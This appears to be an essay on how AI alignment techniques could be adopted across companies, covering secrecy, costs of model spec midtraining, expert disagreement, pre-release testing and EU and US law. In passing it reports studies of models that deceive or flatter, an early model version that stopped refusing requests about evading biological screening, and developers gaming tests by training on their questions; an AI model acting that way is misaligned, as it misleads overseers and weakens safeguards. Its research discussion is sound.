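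People in the self-driving car industry regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data, according to the essay's summary of a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues. Their customers already worry about crashes. If AI customers come to care as much about misbehaving models, AI companies may share less of what they know about safety.

Competitors most want to adopt the techniques that customers notice, but the company that invented them also has the most reason to keep those techniques secret. A researcher who wants a technique to spread should therefore get the company's permission to publish before starting the project, when nobody knows what the result will be worth.

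### Whether new techniques help only cautious companies

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that even published techniques could raise P(doom), slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. According to the paper, cautious companies adopt each new safeguard and slow down, while reckless ones ignore it and get ahead. The reckless companies then attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their own research, until the least careful company leads the field. The paper recommends spending much more on lobbying for rules that apply to everyone.

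An invented example suggests how large the direct effect might be. Suppose two companies each release a model every 16 weeks, and one adopts a safeguard that adds two weeks of testing to each release. In three years (156 weeks), the company with the safeguard will release 156 / 18 ≈ 8.7 models and the other 156 / 16 ≈ 9.8, a difference of about one release. A single good idea might close that gap, but it would grow if the faster company's models also sped up its research.

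The argument depends on safeguards slowing companies down, which the author acknowledges may be its weakest premise. Preference training was an exception, because it gave companies a better product, and both cautious and less cautious ones adopted it. Some newer methods also take little computing power. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, and each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one AI chip. The best methods significantly reduced the misbehaviour while largely preserving the model's general ability, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The largest commercial models are much bigger than that, so their developers would have to repeat the tests.

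The argument is more convincing for safeguards that require a company to delay a release or give up a profitable use. Several companies have already weakened their promises to pause development. Researchers can make a training method cheaper, but they can't do much to reduce what a company loses by pausing for six months while its competitors keep going. A common rule may be the only way to get less cautious companies to adopt such safeguards.

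### How alignment differs from software security

A company may reasonably doubt that an alignment technique works, whereas nobody seriously doubts that loading a safetensors file is safer than loading an unrestricted pickle file. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", meaning that the model may behave well in situations like those in its training but not elsewhere.

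OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* studies midtraining, an extra stage between a model's general training on large amounts of text and its final training as an assistant. OpenAI trained a model at this stage on documents about AI systems behaving badly. The model then behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after it learned to reason through problems. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad behaviour. OpenAI tested one model and remains hopeful about other versions of the method.

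Experts also disagree about which ideas are worth trying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. When two researchers compared the same pair of proposals, they initially preferred the same one only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Overall agreement was no higher after they discussed the proposals with a colleague (49%), but it was 68% among the post-discussion judgments they felt strongly confident about.

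The team then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. To estimate how often other experts would agree, they took a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher. These scores favored the same proposal 77% of the time, and 83% of the time in the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both.

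The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. This is barely better than guessing, so an advocate can't yet settle a disagreement between experts by asking an AI model which technique is more promising.

A LessWrong commenter on the study, *TASTE: can AI models judge AI safety research proposals*, calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes to read and discuss each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The proposals were also only plans, and experts would presumably agree more about a technique with results. Still, an engineer who rejects another company's technique may sincerely expect it to fail, in which case test results might change their mind but more pressure won't.

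Outsiders can test how a company's model behaves, even though they can't inspect its training. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an OpenAI model before its release in November 2026. OpenAI gave the testers versions with different safeguards switched off. With the separate screening programs off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, though earlier models had refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. Versions with all the normal safeguards had refused throughout.

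An outsider who could test only the finished product would have missed this problem. Companies that want credit for a technique should therefore let testers examine it separately from their other safeguards.

Adoption is also easier because there are few AI companies to persuade and they replace their models quickly. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models from eight developers, released between about October 2025 and August 2026. Nine were from Anthropic. By contrast, Google still has to maintain C++ code that its programmers wrote decades ago. Once an AI company adopts a technique for new models, most of its customers could be using those models within a year. Models that people have already downloaded are an exception, because the developer can't withdraw them.

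Replacing models quickly also gives a company more chances to drop a technique, as the SecureBio case suggests. If each new model has a 95% chance of keeping a safeguard, the chance that all nine of the next nine releases keep it is 0.95⁹, or about 63%. An advocate should check every major release rather than assume the company has adopted the technique permanently.

### What one technique might cost

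Model spec midtraining is a good technique to work through, because it is public but its value to other companies is still uncertain. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, describe three stages:

1. The developer trains a model on general text as usual.
2. The model trains on artificial documents that discuss the developer's specification of how it should behave.
3. The model goes through its usual alignment training.

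The middle stage changes what the model learns from the last one, so two models with the same alignment training can end up with different values if the documents discussed different specifications. Li and colleagues also used the method to substantially reduce misbehaviour by AI agents. They did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and published their code.

OpenAI's negative result doesn't directly contradict theirs, because the documents and later training were different. But a competitor would still want to know whether the benefit persists after a model is trained to reason.

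Suppose a company has $1 billion a year in sales and releases three models a year. Its agents carry out 100 million tasks a year, and one in 10,000 fails, costing the company $40 in refunds and staff time. These failures cost $400,000 a year in total. If midtraining prevented half of them, the company would save $200,000 a year.

The table gives invented costs for three cases. The costs per model cover writing the documents, extra training and testing.

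| Invented case, first year | Set-up | Three models | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company develops its own version | $300,000 | $900,000 | $200,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| It uses good published code | $60,000 | $360,000 | $200,000 | −$220,000 |
| It uses the code, and a large customer asks about agent safety | $60,000 | $360,000 | $450,000 | +$30,000 |

In the last case, the customer's contract would bring $500,000 in profit, and good test results raise the chance of winning it by 50 percentage points, which adds $250,000 to the expected gain. Published code saves the company more than that, but in this example it isn't enough by itself.

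A small loss of performance could outweigh everything in the table. If midtraining made the model slightly worse and cost the company 0.1% of its sales, that would be $1 million. The effect on performance is therefore probably the most important figure for a competitor, but a small test can't measure it well. If a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a loss of one or two points.

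### A procedure for advocates

1. Define a test of adoption. For midtraining, a company could count as an adopter if its technical report on a named model describes training on documents about its own specification. Test behaviour separately, and do so after all the model's training is finished. If a company gets equally good behaviour from another method, leave it alone, since the aim is safer models. Keep some test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

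2. Publish the full cost. Include computing, staff time, failed attempts and any loss of performance, with margins of error. Say which models and later training stages the technique has been through. A competitor that discovers a hidden cost will trust the next paper less.

3. Release working code. It should include a small example that an engineer can run in a day, the documents used in training and the expected results. Ask someone at another organisation to run it before the release, and fix whatever stops them. For midtraining, the most useful addition would be a program that turns any company's specification into training documents, because each company will want to use its own.

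4. Show a gain that customers notice. "Better aligned" means little to a company buying an agent to process invoices. The number of unauthorised payments per 10,000 invoices means much more. If the technique has no such benefit, skip this step and expect to depend on pressure from staff, gatekeepers or governments.

5. Get the technique into shared training and testing tools. A safe example script in a free training library can reach small developers who never read the paper. Larger companies have their own training software but may use public tests. Chen and colleagues, for example, used public tests for deception and for resistance to users who try to get round a model's rules, which other developers can run too.

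6. Find a gatekeeper. A cloud company that sells several developers' models could list their results on the same agent test, and later require a minimum score. A large bank could put the test in its purchasing conditions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could also help companies exchange methods privately. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through it in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The public description doesn't mention sharing alignment techniques, according to *On closed-door AI safety research*, so an advocate could ask the members to add them.

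7. Only then seek a mandate. By this stage, several companies should have used the technique in products, and outsiders should have a test that detects when it fails. A mandate that came earlier might force everyone to use a method that doesn't work. Measures that no company can afford to adopt alone, such as a long pause, are an exception, because waiting for voluntary adoption could mean waiting forever.

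The next useful step for midtraining is to test it at a second company before campaigning for its adoption. If midtraining's effects disappear after reasoning training there too, advocates should drop it and promote something else. If they last, the second company's results will persuade other companies more than another paper from Anthropic would.

### What laws can require

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for them. It can demand documents and evaluate models, which lets it find out about training that outside researchers can't see. If a developer doesn't comply, the Commission can restrict or block the model's sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever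 is higher.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't tell them which alignment technique to use. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives examples of safety measures, including filtering training data and training a model to refuse certain requests. A company can follow the code or show the Commission that another method is adequate. The Act allows the code to be revised, so advocates could ask for midtraining to be added to the examples once there is enough evidence for it. Companies wouldn't have to keep using it after a better technique appears.

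A narrower California law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. The plan must explain how the developer uses national and international standards and the industry's accepted best practices. A technique that became part of such a standard would therefore be harder to ignore, although the law doesn't require companies to adopt it. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but for a company with billions in sales, the risk of a public case may matter more than the fine.

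There is no comparable federal law in the United States. Congress could require a result, such as a low rate of unauthorised actions by AI agents, and let an agency update the tests and the list of accepted methods, so that the law doesn't tie companies to one technique. The agency would need staff who understand the research and enough access to check companies' claims. It should also keep part of each test secret and change it often, because a company that trains its model on last year's questions could pass without making the model safer.
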